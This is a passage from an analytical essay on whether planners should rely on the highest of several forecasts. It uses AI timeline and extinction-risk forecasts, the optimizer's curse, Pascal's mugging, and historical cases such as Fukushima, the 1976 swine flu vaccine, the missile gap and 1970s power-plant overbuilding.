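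Response capacity also raises the probability the highest forecast must have before it is worth planning on. If emergency teams could halve the harm from each missing evaluation team, from 10 million dollars to 5 million, the highest forecast would need a 20% chance of being right to justify 100 teams, instead of 10%. But the institute would have to fund the emergency teams in advance too, and they could not reduce harm that is already irreversible by the time anyone detects it.

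## The case against planning on the highest forecast

A planner who picks the highest of several forecasts tends to pick the one that overestimates the most, even if every forecaster is honest and competent. Sceptics add that the most alarming numbers about AI are guesses, that forecasters may have reasons to exaggerate, and that a large enough imagined loss can justify any expense.

### The highest of several honest forecasts

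Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. The same is true of forecasts. Suppose three forecasts are each right on average. The highest is never lower than the first, so it must be too high on average unless the three always agree. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves a more general version for options whose true values differ.

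Suppose three forecasts are equally good, unbiased and independent, with errors that follow a bell curve. The highest will exceed the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This bias grows to 1.03 with four forecasts and 1.54 with ten. If three such forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive each have a typical error of five years, the earliest will be about four years too early on average.

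The bias is largest when the true values are equal, as they always are when people forecast a single quantity. It is smaller for a ministry that compares three different dangers and prepares for the one with the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a bias of 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The original figure of 0.22 came from an error in their simulation.

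Shared errors also reduce the bias. Suppose two forecasts are each equally likely to be ten teams too high or ten too low. If their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high, and the higher forecast is five teams too high on average. If they always make the same error, picking the higher one adds no bias, but it also adds no protection, because both forecasts are too low whenever one is. AI forecasters who share data and assumptions are closer to this second case.

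A planner who fears a shortfall wants to aim above the true need, so the highest forecast's upward bias does not by itself make it a bad plan. Suppose an institute will need 60 evaluation teams, and each independent forecast has a standard deviation of 20 teams. As before, a missing team costs 9 million dollars and an unneeded one costs 1 million. The table shows how much more each of three plans costs, on average, than a plan made with perfect foresight.

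| | Three forecasts | Ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast, on average | 77 teams | 91 teams |
| Chance that the highest forecast covers the need | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Average loss from planning on the highest (million dollars) | 25 | 31 |
| Average loss from planning on the average | 46 | 25 |
| Average loss from planning on the average plus the best margin | 20 | 11 |

Planning on the highest of three forecasts works fairly well, and much better than planning on their average. With ten forecasts, it works worse than planning on the average, because the extra forecasts make the need easier to estimate but also push up the highest number. The best plan adds about 15 teams to the average of three forecasts but only eight to the average of ten, whereas a planner who always uses the highest forecast would tend to add more teams as the institute hires more forecasters.

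This calculation treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of the same need. In the original example, the institute believes that only one of the three models is right, so the decision still depends on the probability that it is the one with the highest forecast.

The bias is worse when some forecasts are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities, where the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as the rest. The charity with the highest estimate came from the noisy half 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the best of the well-measured charities saved nearly twice as many lives. By the same logic, the highest AI forecast will often come from the least tested method.

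Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner believed beforehand. If both follow bell curves, the estimate gets this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²)

Suppose the institute initially expects to need about 50 teams, with a spread of 20, and then a model predicts 100. If the model's errors have a spread of 10, its forecast gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 90 teams. If the model's errors have a spread of 40, the weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 60. The institute should still add a margin for the remaining doubt, which raises the two plans to about 101 and 83 teams. Planners should therefore discount an unreliable high forecast heavily, though a cautious planner's safety margin will offset part of the discount.

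As titotal acknowledges, nobody observes the true values, so both spreads are partly guesswork. A correction based on bell curves will also cut a justified warning too far if real needs are occasionally extreme.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

For some forecasts, even the size of the error is unknown. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is true of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a government that restricts people because of a forecast must give them reasons they can examine, especially if the restriction harms some people much more than others. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race need not explain them, since anyone can ignore them. Their example of such a restriction is a limit on releasing AI models openly, which would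 hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

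That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

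Track records, the usual way to judge which forecasters to trust, work badly for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second can overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasters, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

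Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score, a rule for grading forecasts, also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have a reason to report the high end of their range.

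This last point is weaker than it looks because, according to a note in the paper, the score rewards reporting the average of the range. A forecaster who thinks that 0.01% and 5% are equally likely to be the right figure should report about 2.5%. A planner needs the same number to minimise expected cost, even though it may feel high.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have little basis for claiming that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for bans, but a much weaker objection to spending. An institute that funds evaluation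 teams forbids nothing, so it only has to justify that spending as it would any other.

Rough probabilities may also be enough to decide on a policy. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it, though their estimates differ eightfold. A halt to AI development might be justified only above a risk of several per cent, and the decision would then depend on which estimate is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against costly, coercive measures that only the highest estimates would justify.

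It is unclear what "the risk without precautions" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable as a normal part of development. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. The lack of a clear baseline matters even for cheap measures, because a planner needs to know how much a precaution would change the risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their dates would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

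Narayanan and Kapoor favour some forecasts about AI, namely those of milestones such as test results or economic effects, because people can check the outcomes and learn who forecasts well. But the milestone also has to be meaningful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy.

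### When the top forecaster sets the plan

If planners announce that they will follow the highest forecast, they give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five forecasters all believe that the institute will need 40 teams, but one of them wants a larger programme and reports 100. The institute then funds 100 teams, and the other four forecasters cannot reduce that number by reporting less, because only the highest forecast counts. If the institute followed the median forecast instead, it would still fund 40 teams despite the exaggeration.

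An institute that minimises expected cost still funds 100 teams if it gives the five forecasts equal weight. It would stay at 40 only if it weighted them by the quality of their evidence and gave the inflated forecast less than 10%.

Planners who expect exaggeration can discount every forecast, but this penalizes honest forecasters. If the institute assumes that forecasters inflate their numbers by a quarter and so cuts them by a fifth, it will treat an honest forecast of 100 as 80. Honest forecasters who notice this will start inflating their numbers so that the discounted figure matches their real estimate.

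Nobody seems to have studied how much AI forecasters inflate their forecasts when planners follow the highest one, so this objection rests on the forecasters' motives. Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon can help a company attract investors or a campaigner win support for regulation. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. They also note that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about growth in the number of components on a chip became a target for the whole industry, and he later called it more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise attract the money and talent that make it come true, and its accuracy would then be poor evidence that the forecaster was impartial.

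Paying forecasters for accuracy helps when the outcome will be known soon. For distant events, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will work for extinction, because forecasters who try harder will find little more evidence, and the medians from the 2022 tournament now give everyone an obvious number to copy. A simpler way for a planner to reduce the incentive to exaggerate is to count only forecasts whose authors have published their reasoning and made some short-term predictions that others can check.

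### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in a short 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging", a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of payment at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, so handing over the wallet would bring Pascal 100 happy days on average. However small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

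Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent every life that might ever follow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that preventing extinction would then always be everyone's top priority, however small its probability. This argument, called "Pascal's mugging", can also sway a planner who minimises expected cost, but it is most dangerous to one who plans on the highest forecast, because someone can always describe a worse outcome.

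One proposed limit is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. This stops the mugger, but whether a danger is ignored then depends on how people divide it up. A factory with a thousand separate faults, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster, has a total risk of about one in 2,000. A manager who checked each fault against the cutoff would repair none of them.

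Another response is to cap the size of the loss, as Weitzman suggested for climate change, though nobody knows where to set the cap. If the worst possible loss is capped at 1,000 trillion dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies spending at most a billion dollars to prevent it. A cap also leads to strange choices about losses close to it. Someone who values the loss of eight billion lives at almost the cap will pay hardly anything extra to protect another eight billion.

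A third limit lowers the probability as the promised stakes rise. This makes sense for the mugger, who can easily promise any amount. The correction for noisy estimates can have a similar effect. Under titotal's approximate rule, an estimate that is ten times as uncertain gets a hundredth of the weight, so a claim ten times as large and ten times as uncertain counts for about a tenth as much. But an asteroid is no less likely to hit the Earth because more people live there, so large stakes are not in themselves a reason to doubt a danger. The correction also assumes bell curves, and is too severe if extreme outcomes are fairly common.

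Whether AI risk resembles the mugging depends on whether the planner considers the chance of extinction or the amount by which a programme would reduce it. A chance of 0.38% or 3% is not tiny, and people insure their homes against less likely events. The reduction could be much smaller. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its current level. On average, it would save about 24,000 of today's eight billion people if the risk is 3%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.38%. Even at a million dollars per life, well below the figure that American agencies use, the programme would be worth 24 billion or 3 billion dollars. These values leave out future generations, so the argument for the programme doesn't rely on infinite stakes. But both values depend on the one ten-thousandth, which I made up for illustration and which would be very hard to estimate for a real programme.

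### Have high AI forecasts been too high?

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of when it would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check.

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a set of software repair tasks would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about 20 billion dollars rather than 18 billion.

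By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of that rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. The figure also depends on the averaging method. In the first grading, averaging the categories gave about 65%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published the individual results.

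*AI 2027* was also faster than some of its authors expected. The scenario had a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, while Lifland's median was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks his date looks more accurate. That supports the sceptics' advice to discount a high forecast. But although the group moved its dates later during 2025, Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026.

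Some predictions of faster AI progress have clearly failed. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges "mostly false". It also records a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, but the company did not achieve it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

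Less extreme forecasters have more often predicted too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
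| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the survey gives no reason to discount forecasters just because they expect them early.

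The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger miss among its experts. Their median forecast for one coding benchmark was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. An older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra also underestimated progress. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, improvement would be about fourfold at the first rate and more than 240-fold at the second. Between 2025 and 2026, the expected date for "weakly general" AI on Metaculus moved later, but this change of opinion does not show that the earlier date was wrong.

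Where progress can be measured, it has recently fallen between the middle forecasts and the fastest ones. A high forecast can still be the right one to plan on if it proves too high. With a critical ratio of 0.9, the right plan is larger than necessary about nine times in ten, so a cautious planner should expect most of the forecasts they rely on to overshoot, and should judge them by how far they overshoot and what that costs. At 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, a milestone that the scenario placed two years ahead would arrive after two years and eight months, and an institute that had followed the scenario would have its teams ready eight months early.

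A forecast can be too unlikely to plan on, even when being late is worse than being early. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. An institute that accepted this estimate, and for which being late was nine times as bad as being early, should not plan on Anthropic's date, because 6% is below its 10% threshold. If being late were 19 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 5% and the institute should plan on that date.

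## What happened when planners used or set aside high projections in other fields

Most AI forecasts have not yet had time to come true or fail. Planners in other fields have faced the same kind of choice between forecasts for decades, and auditors and official inquiries have often recorded which forecasts the planners had, which one they used and what happened.

### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre wave

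In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had several estimates of the largest tsunami the plant might face. The plant's defences could withstand 5.7 metres, a figure from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002, based on the locations of past large earthquakes. A government panel concluded the same year that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. TEPCO modelled a known earthquake from farther north as if it had struck off Fukushima and calculated waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, according to Japan Press Weekly. A third model, based on traces of the Jogan tsunami of 869, gave about 9 metres.

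TEPCO did not reject the high figure but said it needed to check the calculation first. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International covers the next three years. In July 2009 the regulator made any response depend on further research on the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO adjusted its defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres that summer and spent the winter looking for Jogan sediment along the coast. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, but this is weak evidence that the tsunami did not reach the area, since erosion and farming can remove a layer of sand over eleven centuries. TEPCO gave the regulator the 2008 results on 7 March 2011.

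Four days later, the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres above the plant's reference level. According to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the water stood four to five metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The flooding knocked out the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO's engineers had estimated that a sea wall for the larger wave would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. The Japanese government later put the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. If a wall costing 50 billion yen would have prevented that loss, it was worth building if the chance of the larger wave was above about 0.23%. Nobody in 2008 could have known the final cost, but if TEPCO had expected a tenth of it, the threshold would still have been about 2.3%. The government panel had estimated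 the chance of such an earthquake off any one stretch of the coast at about 6% in 30 years. TEPCO would therefore have had good reason to build the wall even if it thought the panel was probably wrong.

A wall ordered in the summer of 2008 would not have been finished in time. Japan's Supreme Court found in 2022 that a wall designed from the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out anyway, because the real earthquake was much larger and the wave came from a different direction. The better plan was to start with cheaper steps that did not depend on the wave's exact height or direction. TEPCO could have sealed the electrical rooms and put spare batteries and generators on higher ground within months, while experts were still debating the wall.

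The official inquiries mostly blamed the company's attitude to risk. The Japanese parliament's commission found that TEPCO's risk management was distorted, and the US National Research Council concluded in 2014 that a weak safety culture had contributed to the accident. TEPCO's planning mistake was to treat doubt about the high projection solely as a reason to plan on the low one. It also set no date for a decision. In 2010, a scientist at a government institute thought reassessing the tsunami risk would take another two or three years, and the plant had no extra protection in the meantime.

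### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

American health officials did the opposite in 1976. In January and February, several hundred soldiers fell ill with flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and a few of them had a swine flu virus. The physician Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one of those few left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The virus was the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic.

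The highest projection for the 1976 swine flu was a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. It was also possible that the virus would never spread beyond Fort Dix, the army base where it was found. Few of the experts expected a disaster. Their private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%, but officials wrote only that there was a strong possibility of one. President Ford announced in March that the government would try to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. The choice looked easy because the program cost so little compared with the number of lives it might save.

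*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the review that the next health secretary commissioned, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. Researchers linked the vaccine to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated. The book describes the syndrome as often paralysing and sometimes fatal. The government stopped the programme in December.

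A rough calculation suggests that officials were right not to ignore the high projection. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, far fewer than in 1918, and that vaccinating everyone in advance would have prevented 60,000 of those deaths, while keeping the vaccine in warehouses until the next outbreak would have prevented 30,000. Vaccinating in advance would then have saved 30,000 more lives in a pandemic. Vaccinating 200 million people would also have led to about 2,000 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one patient in 20 died, about 100 deaths. On average, vaccinating in advance would have saved more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 100 ÷ 30,000, or about one in 300. In March, even the least worried expert put the chance well above that.

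By October, when vaccination began, the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter and nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere. If that brought the chance of a pandemic below one in 300, the better plan was to keep the vaccine in storage. My figures for deaths prevented are guesses. The planners didn't know about Guillain-Barré syndrome, but any unknown side effect would have raised the threshold in the same way.

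The officials' real mistake was to decide together whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so the government had to order it in the spring, but it could have decided later whether to use it. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a pandemic was clearly under way, but he spoke so mildly that several colleagues hardly remembered it. People who wanted to vaccinate at once had a serious argument, that flu might spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate. The strength of that argument depended on how likely a timely warning was, which the government could have reassessed every month. *Reflections*, the review's chapter on lessons, opens with the main recommendation of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that officials who act on very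 little scientific evidence should set in advance the points at which they will formally reconsider.

### Ventilators for the worst case

In the spring of 2020 the British government bought ventilators on the basis of what it called a reasonable worst case. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), by the country's public spending watchdog, shows how quickly that worst case changed.

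| Date in 2020 | Ventilator beds that England might need for Covid-19 patients |
|---|---|
| 12 February | up to 59,000 |
| 1 March | up to 90,000 |
| 17 March | up to 138,000, with 11,300 as the main planning scenario |
| 24 March | up to 17,500 by mid-April |
| 8 April | up to 6,200 in early May |
| In use on 14 April, around the peak | 2,849 |

The scientific advisers had stated that these worst cases were not predictions. The two figures for 17 March came from the same model, and the larger one left out new restrictions. In the model, if three-quarters of people complied with social distancing, the need might fall to between 2,400 and 11,300 beds. The government announced a lockdown on 23 March, so much of the gap between the highest projection and the outcome was due to its own policy. The later, lower figures could also be based on hospital data.

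Hospitals in England reported at the start of March that they had at most about 7,400 ventilators. A shortage would have meant turning away patients who could have lived, while each surplus machine would have cost about £20,000. British officials usually value preventing one death at roughly £2 million in policy appraisals, so a ventilator was worth buying if it had a 1% chance of saving somebody who would otherwise die. The government paid much more for some of them. The price of one Chinese model rose from about £9,000 in mid-March to about £50,000 two weeks later, and at that price the chance had to be 2.5%.

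This calculation easily justifies a large order, but it assumes that the machines would arrive in time and that hospitals could use them, and most met neither condition. By mid-April the government had added about 1,800 ventilators, 1,200 of them on loan from private hospitals and other owners. If England had needed 17,500, the 10,900 in the whole UK would have left at least 6,600 patients without one. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, said the country was lucky that the worst case had not come before the machines did, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*.

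Using a ventilator also requires specialist nurses, oxygen and drugs, and England had only about 4,000 adult critical care beds before the pandemic. Ministers nevertheless adopted a target of 30,000 machines on 15 April, a day after the first wave peaked, partly as insurance against a second. They reached it in August. By mid-September the two purchasing programmes had cost £569 million, and hospitals had received only about 2,150 of the new machines. When the second wave peaked in January 2021, about 4,000 Covid-19 patients in the UK were on ventilators, fewer than half the number of machines the country had owned at the start of the pandemic.

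The National Audit Office was not especially critical. It found that officials had recorded their reasons, controlled costs where they could and recovered some of the money once the need fell. Officials paid for many designs at once because most would fail, and they spent £113 million on designs and factory capacity that they never used. That spending was reasonable in March, when each design was a separate chance of getting machines in time. A better rule would still have funded many designs, but it would have limited the total number of machines to what hospitals could staff and required officials to check the target against the new data before adopting it in April.

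The purchase of protective equipment for health workers shows how much a similar approach can cost on a larger scale. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the public inquiry's findings on pandemic purchasing, puts the amount spent on masks, gowns and gloves at £14.9 billion and the amount wasted at almost £10 billion. Hospitals did not record how fast they used the equipment and nobody knew how many suppliers would deliver, so the modellers made cautious assumptions and greatly overestimated the need. Three teams then bought as much as they could, sometimes competing with one another. Safety margins multiply when each group adds its own. If the modellers add 30% for unknown use, the planners add 30% for suppliers that fail and the buyers add 30% to be safe, the final order is about 2.2 times the original estimate.

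The NHS's surplus of protective equipment came too late to help the nurses who wore bin bags in March 2020. According to MyJoyOnline's *PPE failures left NHS staff poorly protected and wasted £10bn*, the Covid inquiry accepted that too much equipment was better than too little, but only a third of the masks in England's emergency stockpile were usable when the pandemic began. A smaller surplus, bought earlier and kept usable, would have cost less and protected more people.

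### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many such missiles it would soon have. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could field 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of early 1960 gave a lower figure of 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected a number near the top of that range, and all the agencies thought more than 200 unlikely.

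If the United States built too few missiles, the Soviet Union might be tempted to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack, whereas building too many seemed to cost only money. President Eisenhower doubted the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers and resisted calls for a crash programme, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up work on the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine after taking office.

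Satellite photographs then settled much of the argument. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and said about 50, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy suggested that the missiles must exist, which was one of its four reasons. Later evidence points to only about four launchers at the one operational base, so even the lower estimate was too high.

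The Soviet Union could probably have built many more missiles than it did, so the agencies had not simply guessed badly. It chose to deploy only a few of its bulky first model and wait for a better one. The CIA's draft *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and it partly blames the public habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans. A planner who makes this comparison will nearly always find a gap, because a rival could build more at full speed than the planner's own side has budgeted for.

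The excess cost was also higher than it seemed, because the plan could change the outcome being forecast. A rival may build more missiles when it sees more on the other side, whereas building a wall does not make a wave larger. The 1961 estimate stated that Soviet goals would increasingly depend on American developments, including the growing number of protected missile sites. Suppose each side adds half a missile for every one that the other adds. If the United States builds 100 extra missiles because of a mistaken forecast, the Soviet Union adds 50, the United States answers with 25, and so on. The United States ends up with about 133 more missiles and the Soviet Union with about 67 more, so the mistaken forecast has helped to create the threat it described.

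An unneeded missile therefore wastes more than its own price. If a shortfall initially costs nine times as much as an excess, as in the evaluation-teams example, and the rival's response raises the excess cost from 1 to 4, the threshold for planning on the highest projection rises from 10% to 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%.

The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had overtaken it in intercontinental missiles by about 1970. We cannot know how many of the Soviet missiles were a response to the American buildup. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and described the two sides' decisions as reactions to each other.

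A better rule would have put reconnaissance first, since a satellite programme cost far less than a thousand missiles and could show which forecast was right. In the meantime, the United States could make its existing forces harder to destroy, for example by keeping some bombers in the air or ready to take off within minutes. This reduced the damage a Soviet attack could do under any estimate, and it gave the Soviet Union less reason to build more weapons than new American missiles would. According to an internal CIA history (1975), analysts made another improvement at almost no cost in late 1959, when they began counting launchers rather than missiles because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher.

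### Power stations for customers who never came

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for decades before 1973, doubling roughly every ten years. Utilities planned for the same growth to continue, partly because a large power station took about ten years to build and a blackout seemed much worse than some spare capacity. After the oil crisis, prices rose and growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year. At 2.5%, demand grows by 28% in ten years, so a utility that had built for 7% growth over that period had about 54% more capacity than it needed.

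The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-western United States, tried to build five nuclear plants at once, only one of which ever opened. In 1976 the federal agency that supplied much of the region's power warned local utilities that it might not be able to meet their growing needs after 1983. Eighty-eight of them agreed to pay for the last two plants whether or not these ever produced electricity. The expected cost of all five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The group abandoned the last two plants, and a court ruled that many of the utilities had no power to sign the agreements. In 1983 the group then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, which was then the largest municipal default in American history.

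The planners had a lower forecast available in *Energy 1990*, a study commissioned by Seattle. It projected slower growth and found that saving electricity would be cheaper than building new nuclear plants. In 1976 the city declined to join the last two projects. Its reasoning did not require certainty about demand, because a programme to insulate houses can grow or stop from one year to the next, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is worth nothing. A utility that built one plant at a time and filled any gap with insulation and smaller stations would have paid more per unit of electricity if demand had doubled, but far less if it hadn't.

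The plan affected the forecast here too, but in the opposite direction to the missile gap. Utilities raised prices to pay for the new plants, and customers responded by using less electricity, so each plant reduced the need for the next.

Since 2023, American utilities have again been forecasting very fast growth, this time mainly because of data centres for AI. In 2022 their combined forecasts implied that peak demand would rise by about 24 gigawatts in five years. By late 2025 they implied a rise of about 166 gigawatts, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies, which thought the data-centre part might be about 25 gigawatts too high. In Texas, requests to connect large new users passed 200 gigawatts, more than twice the record demand on the state's main grid.

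Many of these requests are for the same data centres, because a developer who wants one site may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can connect first. Even utilities that plan sensibly can then build too much. Suppose a developer asks four utilities for 500 megawatts each but will build only once, so each utility has a one-in-four chance of getting the customer. If a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess, each of them should build according to the critical ratio, and the region ends up with 2,000 megawatts for a 500-megawatt customer. This happens because the utilities treat one customer as four separate risks, so they have to combine their forecasts for the whole region before any of them chooses a plan.

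A utility can also charge developers for power they reserve but don't use. In 2025 AEP Ohio, which serves much of the state, began to require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. The requests in its queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The requirement gives developers much less reason to exaggerate, and makes other customers less likely to pay for a data centre that never opens.

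Nobody yet knows how the current forecasts will turn out, but it would be wrong to dismiss them just because those of the 1970s were too high. Although the requests are a poor measure of demand, some of the growth is real, and many of the data centres are already under construction. In December 2025, the largest American grid operator, PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., held an auction for future capacity and fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. A shortage would raise prices for everyone on the grid.

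### Comparing the cases

| Case | Highest projection | What the planners did | Outcome | A better plan at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 15.7-metre tsunami | Kept defences near 6 metres and studied further | 14–15 metres of water | Protect backup power at once and set a date for deciding on a wall |
| Swine flu | A pandemic like that of 1918 | Vaccinated over 40 million people | No pandemic, some cases of paralysis | Make the vaccine and review the decision to inject it |
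| Ventilators | 138,000 beds | Aimed for 30,000 machines | 2,849 Covid-19 patients on ventilators at the April peak | Order early, up to the number that hospitals could staff |
| Missile gap | Perhaps 500 Soviet missiles by 1961 or 1962 | Sped up missile building | 10–25 launchers by the estimate of 1961, probably fewer | Pay for reconnaissance and protect existing forces first |
| Electricity in the 1970s | About 7% growth a year | Started five nuclear plants at once | 2–3% growth nationally | Build in stages and save electricity |
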